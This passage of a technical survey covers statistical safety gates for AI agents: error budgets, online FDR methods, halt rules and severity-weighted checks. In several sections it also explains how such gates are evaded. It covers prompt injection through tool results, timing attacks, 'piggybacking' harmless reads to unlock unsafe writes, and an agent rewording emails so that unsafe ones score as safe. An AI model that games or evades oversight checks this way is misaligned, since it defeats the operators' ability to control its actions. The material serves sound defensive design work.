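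Failing a run for any failed step can also be too strict. An agent may open the wrong document, notice the mistake and answer correctly, yet the run counts as failed. Likewise, hardly any of the errors that Bahi and Masrur injected into the power grid's forecasts and voltage estimates led to an unsafe action. If the aim is to prevent harm, the label should record only harmful actions.

### Harm done before the run ends

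ToolChain-CRC assigns zero loss to a rejected run, which makes sense for a question-answering system because the user never sees the rejected answer. But if an agent emails a confidential file at its third step, rejecting the run at the end doesn't bring the file back, and the calibration would wrongly count the run as harmless.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by scoring each action before it runs and ending the run at the first score above a threshold. It then checks everything the agent did up to that point against a list of harms, such as private data leaving the system, and counts the run as harmful if any occurred, even if the agent later recovered. Raising the threshold can only let the agent do more, so it never lowers the loss, and CORA's rule works again with whole runs as the data.

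Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A gate that checks only the email may miss the leak. In their calculation, 20% of runs end in a harmful email, the rest end in a harmless one, and the gate's scores are the same for both. To keep the probability of a harmful run at or below 1%, the gate must stop at least 95% of the harmless emails too. G-CARB therefore traces which earlier records the proposed action depends on and gives them to the scorer.

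They tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, 984 for each of two models. In this benchmark, text returned by the agent's tools may contain instructions from an attacker. For comparison, they also calibrated a gate on harm per executed step, counting each harmful run as one harmful event divided by its number of steps. At three of the four limits they report, this gate kept the rate per step within the limit but left the share of harmful runs the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). The gates calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every run.

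On AgentDojo, giving the scorer an equally large random selection of earlier records worked about as well as dependency tracing. Nobody has independently checked the list of harms for errors, and a paraphrased leak could escape it. The recorded runs only cover a gate that stays silent until it ends the run. If the gate explains a refusal and lets the agent try again, as CORA does, the designer needs new calibration runs that include those retries.

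### Alarms during a run

ToolChain-CRC can also raise an alarm before a run ends. It keeps a number that starts at 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by a factor that rises with the measured risk. The designer chooses the factors so that the number doesn't grow on average while the agent's risk stays within the target. If the alarm is set to go off when the number reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the system checks.

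Like an FDR limit on alarms, this guarantee doesn't limit the harmful runs that the alarm misses. The alarm can also be too slow for sudden harm. An agent that fails on 8% of its steps meets an 8% target, so its number must not grow on average, which caps the factor for a failed step at 1/0.08, or 12.5. A single failed step therefore can't raise the number from 1 to 20, even if that step deletes a database.

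*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares alarms that watch a language model solve maths problems step by step. Here too, the limit on false alarms is proved, through calibration, while the share of wrong solutions caught and the delay in catching them are only measured. Simple thresholds caught wrong solutions earlier than methods that model the scores in more detail. One of the detailed methods, designed to be checked at any time, also exceeded its false-alarm limit on one model at the 5% and 10% settings.

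### From one run to a thousand

Even if a gate limits the chance of failure in each run, failures add up across runs. With a limit of 8% per run, a gate may accept 80 failed runs in 1,000, and if runs are independent, the chance of at least one failed run in 50 is 98%. There may be more harmful actions than failed runs, because a run with 30 harmful actions counts as one failure.

A company that wants at most a 1% chance of any accepted failure in 1,000 runs can apply Bonferroni again, this time to the runs. Each run then gets a limit of 0.001%, which requires at least 99,999 calibration runs. At 1,000 runs a day, collecting them takes 100 days, and the agent and its tasks will probably have changed by then. To split the limit, the company also has to know in advance how many runs or actions there will be, which is impossible for an agent that works with no fixed end.

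## An agent that never stops: error budgets over an open-ended stream

An agent that sorts a company's email or maintains its servers can run for years, so the designer of its gate can't divide an error limit by a known number of actions. Statisticians call this problem online testing, where hypotheses arrive one at a time and the tester must decide on each before seeing the next. An online gate releases the $t$-th action if its p-value is at most a level $\alpha_t$, and the designer needs a rule that sets this level using only information from earlier actions.

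### Spending a fixed allowance

Alpha-spending fixes all the levels in advance so that they add up to α. One common choice is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2},$$

which works because the numbers $1/t^2$ add up to $\pi^2/6$. By the same argument as for Bonferroni, the expected number of unsafe releases over the whole endless stream is at most α, and so is the FWER. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits the method to Dean Foster and Robert Stine and notes that it tolerates any dependence between the p-values.

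With α = 1%, the gate tests the first action at 0.61%, the tenth at 0.006% and the 100th at about $6\times10^{-7}$. With 999 calibration actions, the gate's p-values can't fall below 0.001, so it could release only the first two actions. A different sequence of levels would help a little. With n calibration actions, every action the gate might release needs a level of at least $1/(n+1)$, and the levels add up to α, so at most $\alpha(n+1)$ actions can ever qualify, which is 10 here. An agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day would need about 36.5 million calibration actions for all of one year's proposals to qualify.

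More data would only postpone the problem. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) study an endless stream in which the test scores are normally distributed and a fixed fraction of the nulls are false. They prove that if the levels fall as a power of $t$, the expected number of correct rejections is finite. A gate that uses such levels therefore releases a finite number of safe actions and then holds everything.

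Tian and Ramdas also try to recover some of the lost releases with online fallback, a method that passes the level of each released action on to later ones. Reusing the level does not raise the FWER, because releasing a safe action is not an error, and if the action was unsafe, a family-wise error has already occurred. If the gate passes the whole level to the next action and keeps releasing, the first three levels are 0.61%, 0.76% and 0.83%. But a hold forfeits the accumulated level, so if the gate holds the fourth action, the fifth gets only 0.024%. In simulations, fallback helped noticeably only when the correct rejections were clustered at the start.

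Adaptive spending recovers much more. It uses none of the error budget on a test whose p-value is below a cut-off such as 0.5, because most such p-values come from false nulls, which for a gate are safe actions. The gate moves to the next level in the sequence only after a p-value above the cut-off. If 990 of the first 1,000 p-values were below 0.5, the next action is in position 11 and gets a level of 0.0025%, about 4,000 times higher than under plain alpha-spending. ADDIS-Spending, the method Tian and Ramdas recommend, adds a second correction for unsafe actions whose p-values are larger than they need to be.

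Both methods require the p-values of unsafe actions to be independent of the other p-values. Tian and Ramdas allow dependence within a fixed number of steps, but then treat the most recent steps as if their p-values had been unfavourable. If an action can depend on the previous 50, the position is never better than 51 after the first 50 actions, so the level in the example would be at most 0.0001%. Releasing an action at that level requires nearly a million calibration actions.

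### Earning the allowance back

In 2008 Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing, which replaces the fixed allowance with a starting amount of "alpha-wealth" that each test reduces and each rejection increases. Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari later developed a version called LORD. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an improved version, LORD++.

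LORD++ controls FDR instead of FWER. Like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, it keeps a cautious estimate of the unsafe share of releases at or below α. LORD++'s estimate is the sum of the test levels so far divided by the number of releases, so each new release lets that sum grow by another α. The first release allows a smaller increase, because the FDR formula divides by $\max(R,1)$, which is 1 both before and after it.

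The table shows six actions with α = 10% and a starting wealth of 5%. The first release earns 5% and each later one earns 10%. The gate spends half of every amount on the next test, a quarter on the one after, and so on. The last column shows alpha-spending with the same schedule.

| Action | p-value | LORD++ level | LORD++ decision | Sum of levels ÷ releases | Alpha-spending level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
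| 1 | 0.010 | 2.5% | release | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.020 | 3.75% | release | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.300 | 6.9% | hold | 6.6% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 3.4% | hold | 8.3% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 1.7% | release | 6.1% | 0.31% |
| 6 | 0.050 | 5.9% | release | 6.0% | 0.16% |

The third action's level is the sum of 0.625% from the starting wealth, 1.25% from the first release and 5% from the second. The level then falls to a quarter of that after two holds in a row, and rises again after the fifth action is released. The fourth and sixth actions have the same p-value, but LORD++ releases only the sixth, because it comes just after a release. Alpha-spending would have released only the first two actions.

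SAFFRON, a successor to LORD++, saves error budget on tests with small p-values, much as adaptive spending does. The FDR proofs for SAFFRON and LORD++ assume that the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Neither assumption is safe for an agent, because its actions build on one another.

Methods based on e-values need weaker assumptions. They release an action when its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_t$. The simplest, e-LOND, multiplies a fixed sequence of levels by the number of earlier releases plus one, and it tolerates any dependence between the e-values. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, let the level depend on past spending as well. Their e-LORD method uses

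$$\alpha_t = \omega_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)\left(\alpha-\sum_{j<t}\frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1}\right),$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the number of earlier releases, the last bracket is the remaining budget and $\omega_t$ is the fraction of it that the gate spends on this test. Unlike in LORD++, releases never add to the budget. They make later tests cheaper, so that after 99 releases a test at a level of 1% uses up only 0.01% of budget. The proof requires that an unsafe action's e-value average at most 1 given all the earlier decisions.

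Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated streams of 500 correlated tests with a 5% limit. SAFFRON far exceeded the limit. LORD++ stayed within it, though no theorem guarantees this for such data. Both e-LORD and a similar adaptation of SAFFRON, e-SAFFRON, found many more true effects than e-LOND. They then searched seven months of New York taxi counts for unusual half-hours, with a 10% limit:

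| Method | Half-hours flagged | Share outside five known events |
|---|---|---|
| e-LORD | 47 | 8.5% |
| e-SAFFRON | 46 | 8.7% |
| e-LOND | 33 | 6.1% |

Most of the additional flags were correct, since the shares correspond to four, four and two flags outside the known events. But this is a single data set, and its flags are alarms rather than releases.

Two papers from 2026 improve these methods further. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) constructs versions of e-LOND that never release less than the original, sometimes release more, and remain valid under any dependence. They also control a stricter quantity, the expected value of the highest bad share reached at any time, which suits a gate whose operator may look at the record on any day. In the first version, the computation for decision $t$ grows with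 $t^2$, so it becomes slow on long streams. In a second version, it grows only with $\log t$.

*SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026; unrelated to Bai and Jin's SCoRE) restores some or all of the error budget used by a test when the evidence is stronger than necessary. At a level of 1%, the gate needs an e-value of 100 to release an action. The amount restored is $\alpha_te_t-1$, capped at the test's level $\alpha_t$, so an e-value of 101 already restores the full 1%. This suits an agent whose actions are mostly harmless, because clear releases leave the budget unchanged and only holds and narrow releases reduce it.

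### Harmless reads that pay for unsafe writes

An agent that has read 9,900 harmless files can make 100 unsafe writes and still keep its share of unsafe actions at 1%. Online methods can allow this because past releases can lower the evidence required for the next action. Suppose a gate uses Kuang and colleagues' version of e-LORD with a 1% limit and always spends 0.5% of the remaining budget. The first read needs an e-value of 20,000. If the gate releases all 9,900 reads with a full refund, the budget is intact and the multiplier is 9,901, so the next action needs an e-value of only about 2.

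If the agent now proposes only unsafe writes, almost half of the first ones could get through. The level falls by about 0.5% with each hold, and the remaining levels add up to about 99, so the guarantee allows roughly 100 unsafe writes. Without the refund, the same rule would have used up nearly all its budget during the reads and would hold every write.

Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking". In their simulations, it can produce a burst of false discoveries while the FDR over the whole stream stays within its limit. LORD++ is less prone to piggybacking than the refund rule. After a long unbroken series of releases, its level approaches α, which is four times the level of the first test in the six-action example.

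Their remedy is a decaying memory. With a discount $d$ slightly below 1, a release from $k$ steps ago counts as $d^k$ in both the numerator and the denominator of the FDR. If $d = 0.99$, the 9,900 reads together count as about 100 releases. One unsafe write then brings the unsafe share to 1%, and a second brings it to about 2%.

Decaying memory prevents the burst, but it allows just as much harm if the harm is spread out. If a gate makes one unsafe release in every 100, at random, the discounted share of unsafe releases stays around 1%, but after 10,000 releases the gate has let through about 100 unsafe actions.

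Forgetting also addresses the opposite problem, "alpha-death", in which a long stretch without rejections drains the wealth until the method can hardly reject anything. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) considers this the biggest practical problem of FDR control in its field, where true anomalies are rare. A gate is in a better position because most proposals are safe and most tests should end in a release. It is most likely to run out of wealth after a long series of unsafe proposals, such as during an attack. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that a method with too little wealth should pause until its memory has faded and then restart. For a gate under attack, it may be better to stay shut until a person has checked the situation.

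### A separate budget for each class of action

Separate budgets address piggybacking more directly because reads no longer increase the number of errors allowed among writes. If reads and writes each have a 1% FDR limit, 9,900 reads and 100 writes may still include 100 errors, but on average at most one of them is an unsafe write.

This works only if the classes are accurate. A request for a web page looks like a read, but an agent could leak private data to an outsider through the page's address while using the lenient budget. Each class also needs its own calibration data, and a class with few releases gains little error budget. Splitting the actions into dozens of small classes would make this worse and would weaken the overall limit, as Yekutieli's approximation showed for families with one release each.

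A separate FDR limit still lets harm grow with use, as it did for the hospital's reports. One unsafe write in 100 is tolerable for edits that a user can undo but far too many for deletions of customer records. The designer could apply alpha-spending to deletions alone. With a 1% limit and 9,999 calibration actions, at most 100 deletions could ever qualify for automatic release, and a person would have to approve the rest. This cap is impractical for reads but may be acceptable for rare actions.

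Ramdas and colleagues offer weights as an alternative to separate budgets. If a write has a weight of 100 and a read a weight of 1, then after 9,900 safe reads a single unsafe write brings the weighted share to exactly 1%. But their decision rule multiplies the level by the weight, so heavier items are easier to reject. That makes sense for a company that most wants to find its important discoveries, but in a gate it would make the most dangerous actions the easiest to release. To prevent this, the designer would have to divide the basic level for writes by at least their weight.

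### Late outcomes, feedback and timing

None of these FDR methods checks whether a released action turned out to be safe, so an unsafe release adds as much to the error budget as a safe one. An attacker who fools the gate therefore also makes it more permissive. Crediting only releases that later proved harmless would be more cautious, but a wrong payment may not be discovered until an account is reconciled weeks later, and the agent may have made thousands of decisions by then.

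Outcomes can still improve the calibration as they arrive, but each recalibration is another chance to set the threshold too loose. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) adds a safety margin that shrinks as the data grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk per decision then stays at or below α after every update. Because of this margin, the paper's formula requires a gate with α = 1% and δ = 5% to hold every action until it has 718 labelled outcomes, compared with 99 under the rule that CORA uses.

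The method assumes that the calibration data are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases, or from one that differs in a known way. A gate's own record doesn't meet this condition, because nobody learns what a held action would have done. Calibrating on released actions alone would leave out the ones that looked most dangerous. Like CORA's limit, the guarantee applies to each decision and doesn't cap the total error over the stream.

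The gate's decisions also change what the agent proposes next, which is the deeper problem Ray raised. If the gate holds an email and the agent rewords it, e-LORD remains valid only if unsafe rewordings still have e-values that average at most 1. Recorded runs without holds can't establish this. e-LOND allows any dependence among the e-values, but they must still be valid for the actions the agent actually proposes. That requirement can fail if the agent learns which wording scores well, because it can then make every unsafe email look safe.

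An attacker can also choose when to act. In the six-action example, an attacker with an action whose p-value is 0.05 would fail at step 4 but succeed at step 6. The levels depend only on past decisions and the designer's settings, so anyone who knows both can calculate the best moment, or create it by making the agent read harmless files first. Waiting lets the attacker place the permitted errors where they do the most damage, though it doesn't by itself break the FDR guarantee if the p-values remain valid.

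### Stopping for good

A gate can also limit the total by shutting the agent down. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses tasks, carries them out and saves its results. The paper counts irreversible actions that the operator did not authorise, such as a transfer or a deletion. Fixed rules catch some of these, for example an action outside the permitted scope. Others satisfy every rule, and only a checker, usually another language model, can recognise them. The agent is halted as soon as the checker detects an unauthorised action, or when the number of actions flagged by the rules reaches a budget of $B$.

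If an iteration contains at most $m$ irreversible actions, and the checker detects an iteration with a hidden violation with probability at least $\delta_M$, then

$$E[\text{unauthorised actions}] \;\le\; B+m-1+\frac{m}{\delta_M},$$

however long the agent runs. The first part, $B+m-1$, covers violations visible to the rules. The agent may be one short of its budget when it takes up to $m$ more actions before the next count. The last part covers the hidden violations. Each iteration that contains one has at least a $\delta_M$ chance of being the agent's last, so on average there are at most $1/\delta_M$ such iterations, with at most $m$ actions in each.

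With $B = 1$ and one irreversible action per iteration, a checker that always has at least an 83% chance of detection gives a bound of 2.2 unauthorised actions. If that minimum is only 19%, the bound rises to 6.3. Allowing ten irreversible actions per iteration raises the 2.2 bound to 22. Alpha-spending gives a far smaller bound, such as 0.01, but does so by releasing almost nothing. The halt rule lets the agent work normally until something goes wrong, but it doesn't keep the FWER low, because the checker checks each iteration only after its actions have taken effect.

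The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and the number per iteration has a fixed maximum.
- The checker's chance of detecting a hidden violation never falls below $\delta_M$, whatever has happened before, and every detection halts the agent.
- The count of flagged actions never goes down during an episode, even if the agent restarts or restores its memory from a backup.

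Good engineering can plausibly secure the first and third. The second is much harder to justify, because it requires a minimum detection rate and a test set gives only an average. If an attacker finds a kind of action that the checker never detects, $\delta_M$ is zero and hidden violations are no longer bounded. The bound of $B+m-1$ on visible violations would still hold, since it doesn't depend on any model's output.

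The bound also doesn't account for false alarms, and over an endless stream even rare false alarms eventually stop a harmless agent. If the checker wrongly halts 0.4% of iterations, the agent runs for 250 iterations on average before a false alarm stops it. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the checker halt the agent only after earlier evidence of an attack or after an irreversible action has gone through.

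A temporary restriction would be less disruptive, but an attacker can wait it out. Wu and colleagues consider a risk score that blocks sensitive actions while it is at least 0.5 and falls by 30% after each quiet iteration. A warning that raises it to 0.8 blocks those actions for only one quiet iteration, because the score is 0.56 after the first and 0.39 after the second. They therefore stop the score from falling once a rule has detected certain violations, such as tampering with the agent's memory. When they tested this permanent restriction on ordinary work, the agent completed none of its task sets in full.

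Wu and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to lift the restriction explicitly, for a stated purpose. But their bound covers only a single episode. If the operator clears each halt and starts a new episode with a fresh count, the total again grows with time, and after 50 restarts it can reach 51 times the bound.

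## Weighing actions by consequence and reversibility

The halt rule in the previous section counts a mistaken $5 transfer and a deleted customer database as one unauthorised action each. A designer who wants the count to reflect harm must give each action a severity. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that call tools such as search engines, file systems and payment services. Its gate multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the harm it would do, and uses the product to decide how thoroughly to check it.

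### How CASEL chooses a check

CASEL first estimates the failure probability $p$, the chance that the action is wrong for the task, the rules or the current state of the system. Failures include more than unsafe actions. For example, a search for the wrong word also counts. CASEL then estimates the consequence $c$, the harm the action would cause if it were wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each tool has a fixed severity that depends on whether it can change data, use special privileges, access sensitive information or move money. The gate adjusts this severity for the size of the action, such as the number of records or the sum involved. The product $pc$ is the expected loss.

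The gate also assigns each action to a reversibility class: read-only, reversible, compensable (the effect can be made up for, for example with a refund) or irreversible. The class determines which checks are possible but does not enter the product. CASEL can try out a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but it never uses a sandbox for an irreversible commitment. It can ask a person to approve compensable and irreversible actions. For actions of any class, CASEL can also run the action directly, verify it with a further automatic check, ask the user what they meant, or decline to act.

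Among the possible options, CASEL picks the option $m$ with the lowest cost

$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,pc + \lambda\,k(m) + \mu\,q(m).$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of failures that remain after the check, $k$ is the computation it uses and $q$ is the burden it puts on people. The weights λ and μ convert $k$ and $q$ into units of harm. A stronger check is therefore worth using only if it removes more expected harm than it adds in weighted computation and burden.

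In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, 42% of failures remain with verification, 15% with a sandbox and 4% with approval. The table applies their costs, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, to three invented calls, each with a 20% chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues list only three interaction costs for four options, so the table assumes that direct execution and verification have none. The lowest cost for each call is in bold.

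| | Web search | Edit to a shared file | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility class | read-only | reversible | irreversible |
| Consequence c | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Expected loss pc | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Cost of running directly | **0.010** | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Cost of verifying | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Cost of using a sandbox | – | **0.045** | – |
| Cost of asking for approval | – | – | **0.061** |

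CASEL runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and sends the transfer to a person, whereas a gate based only on failure probability would treat all three calls alike. If approval were unavailable, CASEL would verify the transfer instead, and the chance of a wrong transfer would be 8.4% rather than 0.8%.

The same rule can let a serious, irreversible action run unchecked. Verification removes 58% of the expected loss but adds 0.02, so it lowers the total only when the expected loss is above about 0.034. A transfer with a consequence of 0.9 runs directly if its failure probability is below 3.8%. At a failure probability of 3%, an average of 30 in every 1,000 such transfers would be wrong. The reversibility class allows approval but never requires it, so a designer who wants a person to see every large transfer needs a separate rule.

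### Each criterion picks a different gate

Zhang and colleagues simulated the gates with 20 random seeds. Each seed had 6,000 test runs of 20 actions, or 120,000 test actions, of which 58% were read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. Some runs were harder than others, so failures clustered. The last four gates in the table use the same amount of compute on average, and all four can use verification, a sandbox and approval.

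| Gate | Runs without any error | Runs with a serious error | Mean harm per run | Computing cost per action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0 | 0% |
| Verify everything | **58.8%** | 15.47% | 0.180 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Rank by failure probability | 48.8% | 14.75% | 0.184 | 0.486 | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 43.5% | **4.38%** | 0.136 | 0.486 | 13.8% |
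| Rank by probability × consequence | 46.3% | 5.82% | **0.120** | 0.486 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 47.0% | 7.02% | 0.123 | 0.486 | 8.7% |

The first measure is one minus the family-wise error rate (FWER), with the run as the family and every error counted equally. The second is also an FWER, but it counts only errors with a consequence of at least 0.45. Mean harm adds up the consequences of all errors in a run, so it is the expected number of errors weighted by severity.

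Verifying everything gives the most error-free runs but uses about twice as much compute as the other gates. It does well on this measure because most actions are reads, and a wrong search spoils a run as much as a wrong transfer does. Ranking by consequence sends 13.8% of actions to a person, nearly as many as the 14% that are irreversible. This leaves few checks for reads, so it has the fewest error-free runs of the four gates that use equal compute. Ranking by the product results in the least total harm because it doesn't use checks on high-consequence actions that are almost certainly right.

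CASEL is not the best on any of the three measures, but it requests only about 1.7 approvals per run, compared with 2.5 for the gate that ranks by the product. When Zhang and colleagues matched the two gates on total cost, including the burden on people, CASEL had slightly less total harm (0.123 against 0.126) but still had more runs with a serious error (7.02% against 6.22%).

All of these results depend on assumed rates at which the checks catch errors. Zhang and colleagues did not measure those rates, and they say the simulation does not show how the gates would perform in practice. The most doubtful assumption is that human approval stops 96% of errors. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. At that rate, the loss from asking for approval of the transfer in the first table would be 0.209, higher than the loss from running it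 unchecked.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens if every check is half as effective. The share of runs with a serious error rose to 21.0% for CASEL and 24.3% for the gate that ranks by failure probability. But reviewers in that test still caught about 48% of errors, compared with 29% for automatic verification, so the test doesn't show which gate is best if tired reviewers catch fewer errors than software.

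### Matching the check to the action

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of CASEL without reversibility-aware routing. This version could only verify actions or run them directly, and the share of runs with a serious error rose from 7.02% to 15.53%. The share was 15.47% for each of three other gates that rely on verification alone, although their compute use ranged from 0.42 to 1.00 per action. Each gate already verified nearly every action that could do serious harm, so further verification went to harmless reads, and only a stronger kind of check could reduce the error rate.

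This comparison does not isolate the value of knowing an action's class, because it also removes the sandbox and the human reviewer. The gate that ranks by failure probability has both and matches them to the class, but it still has serious errors in 14.75% of runs because it uses many of its checks on actions that can't do much damage. The low rates in the simulation come from gates that use stronger checks and take consequence into account.

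Verification and sandboxes don't remove errors caused by missing information about what the user wanted, because an action can work perfectly and still be the wrong one. In a further test, 10% of actions lacked this information, as when someone requests a transfer without naming the account. Zhang and colleagues assumed that asking the user a question removes 95% of these errors. With such questions, 8.4% of runs had a serious error, compared with 18.5% for CASEL without them, using the same amount of compute.

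An action's reversibility class can be hard to determine. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive, so someone must decide what is prohibitive. *POLAR* (2026) gives tool calls graded reversibility scores. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score, and a call that can only be compensated for loses part of it. A conditionally reversible call keeps its score while the condition holds, then drops to zero. For example, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday becomes irreversible after Friday.

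Even an exact inverse helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Misclassifying an action's reversibility does more damage in CASEL than in a gate that treats reversibility as one factor in a score. If CASEL classifies a permanent deletion as a reversible edit, it can no longer choose human approval. Zhang and colleagues tested errors in the probability, the consequence and the effectiveness of checks, but not in the reversibility class.

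### Why a budget for the whole run increased harm

For each run, CASEL can also keep a running total of the estimated expected loss from actions that run directly. An action that would take the total above 0.08 must go through a check. With the same amount of computation, keeping this total raised the share of runs with a serious error from 7.02% to 11.82% and the mean harm from 0.123 to 0.167.

The budget forces the gate to check harmless actions late in a run. Eight searches like the one in the first table use up the whole budget of 0.08. CASEL must then verify the ninth, which removes only 0.006 of expected loss but adds 0.02 for the check itself. To stay within the same amount of compute, the gate has to check other actions less. With the budget, an irreversible action went to a person only if its expected loss was above about 0.089, compared with about 0.052 without the budget. The share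 of actions sent to a person fell from 8.7% to 4.3%.

This result depends on computing being the scarce resource. Zhang and colleagues found that the budgeted version does about as well as plain CASEL when both send the same share of actions to a person.

The budget also fails to cap the harm. The proof requires each charge to be at least the action's true expected loss, but even a well-calibrated estimate is often too low. In the simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly. Their harm exceeded the budget of 0.08 by 2%. Errors that the checks missed, which the budget does not count, added another 0.086 per run.

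### Weighted versions of the standard criteria

Statisticians have their own tools for errors of unequal importance. In 1997 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a weighted false discovery rate (FDR), which averages the kind of weighted share that the previous section calculated for reads and writes. If action $i$ has a severity weight of $a_i$, the criterion is the expected value of

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{unsafe releases}} a_i}{\sum_{\text{all releases}} a_i}.$$

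Suppose deletions have a weight of 100 and reads a weight of 1, and a gate releases 890 safe reads, 10 safe deletions and 2 unsafe actions. The unweighted unsafe share is 0.22% whether the two unsafe actions are reads or deletions. The weighted share is 0.11% if both are reads and 9.6% if both are deletions.

The weights also appear in the denominator, which causes two problems. If every action has a weight of 100, the weights cancel, so an agent that only deletes databases may make the same share of errors as one that only reads files. Safe deletions also earn a large allowance for unsafe ones. Basu, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing*, show how this works when the tester knows each hypothesis's chance $\ell_i$ of being a true null. In their slightly different version of the criterion, a ratio of averages, each rejection uses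 up

$$a_i(\ell_i-\alpha)$$

of an allowance, and the total must be zero or less on average. With a 1% limit, a deletion that has a 0.2% chance of being unsafe adds 0.8 to the allowance. That is enough to release another deletion with a 1.8% chance of being unsafe.

The best way to use this allowance is to release every action whose $\ell_i$ is at or below α and then rank the rest by expected gain per unit of allowance. This follows from a proof by Basu and colleagues, translated here to gates, and resembles SCoRE's ranking by loss and reward.

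A designer can instead split a FWER limit unequally, since Bonferroni's argument works for any shares that add up to α. Basu and colleagues describe a proposal for growth data that gives the main variable a larger share than a secondary one, because researchers most want to detect effects there. A gate designer would do the opposite and give dangerous actions a smaller share. In a run of 45 reads and 5 deletions with a 1% limit, an equal split allows 0.02% per action. Reserving 0.01% for the five deletions together allows 0.002% for each and raises the limit for each read to 0.022%. The deletions then need at least 49,999 calibration actions instead of 4,999. A run with a wrong read still counts as failed, so nearly all of the 1% covers errors that hardly matter.

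Severity-weighted expected harm avoids these problems. If $c_i$ is the harm from an unsafe release of action $i$, then

$$E[\text{total harm}] = \sum_i c_i\,P(\text{action } i \text{ is an unsafe release}),$$

whatever the dependence between actions. To keep the total for $m$ actions at or below $B$, the designer can give each action an error limit of $B/(mc_i)$. With $B = 0.01$ and 50 actions, a deletion with a harm of 1 gets a limit of 0.02%, while a read with a harm of 0.02 gets 1%. Safe reads do not earn a larger allowance for deletions. The same budget also limits the chance of a total harm of 1 or more to 1%, since a higher chance would push the average above 0.01.

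For this guarantee, the designer must know the number of actions in advance and have calibration data for each kind. CASEL instead certifies a limit on the average severity-weighted loss per action that runs directly. With 40,000 calibration records, each from a different run, the strictest limit that Zhang and colleagues could certify in all 20 seeds was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. An average of 0.014 allows one action in 71 to do the maximum harm if the others do none.

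### When an average hides a disaster

Suppose one agent does $100 of damage in one run in ten, and another does $1 million of damage in one run in 100,000. Both do $10 of damage per run on average, so a limit on expected harm per run would allow both or neither. A small business could absorb the first agent's mistakes as a running cost, but one mistake by the second might bankrupt it.

Averaging can also hide risk within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that pays an invoice, where text from a web page or email might change the payment details. If a gate averages the loss over all fields in the payment request, the average can stay within its limit even when the loss for the recipient or account field exceeds that field's limit. The paper's method therefore calibrates the gate separately for each kind of field.

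In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) limit the average of the worst outcomes. Before each step, their system, TAS, samples 200 possible agent outputs, gives each a risk cost and averages roughly the highest 5%. It compares this average with what is left of the run's budget of 20. If the average is too high, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, it ends the run with a safe standard reply. The formula gives more weight to samples with higher risk costs, but with the published settings the largest weight is only about 5% above the smallest.

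In the example above, the average over the worst 5% of runs is $100 for the first agent and $200 for the second. The second agent looks only twice as bad because the disaster makes up one five-thousandth of the worst 5%. About one in 500 samples of 200 runs would contain the disaster, and in the others the second agent would look harmless. A sample of this size is better suited to harms with a probability of about 1% per run, which it would include 87% of the time.

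Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four large language models on attacks that insert malicious instructions into the user's request. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 77% without a defence. When the researchers replaced the tail average with an ordinary average, the success rate rose to 79%. This comparison may overstate the tail measure's advantage, because an ordinary average is never higher than the average of the worst cases, so the same budget of 20 became easier to meet. A fairer test would have tightened the budget until both versions blocked equally many harmless actions. The success rate also counts every attack equally, however much damage it does. Pan and colleagues report lower tail costs for TAS than for other defences, but they measured the costs of every defence with the same risk scorer, and TAS uses this kind of score to make its decisions.

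TAS raises the cost of irreversible actions, whereas CASEL uses irreversibility to choose a different check. The rule-based part of the TAS cost multiplies a base value by 1.3 for an ordinary write and by 2.2 for an irreversible action. An irreversible action in the second-highest risk category has a cost of 13.2 if it involves no outsiders or personal data, which fits within a fresh budget of 20 and requires no human approval. A low-risk read has a cost of 0.4, so by this part of the score alone, 50 harmless reads use up the budget, much as eight searches did in CASEL.

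Removing the budget from CASEL reduced harm, but removing the shared budget from TAS made it much worse, with attacks succeeding 86% of the time. CASEL still weighs every action and checks the risky ones without its budget, whereas TAS relies on the budget to decide which actions to reject and has little else to stop an attack.

### Putting a number on severity

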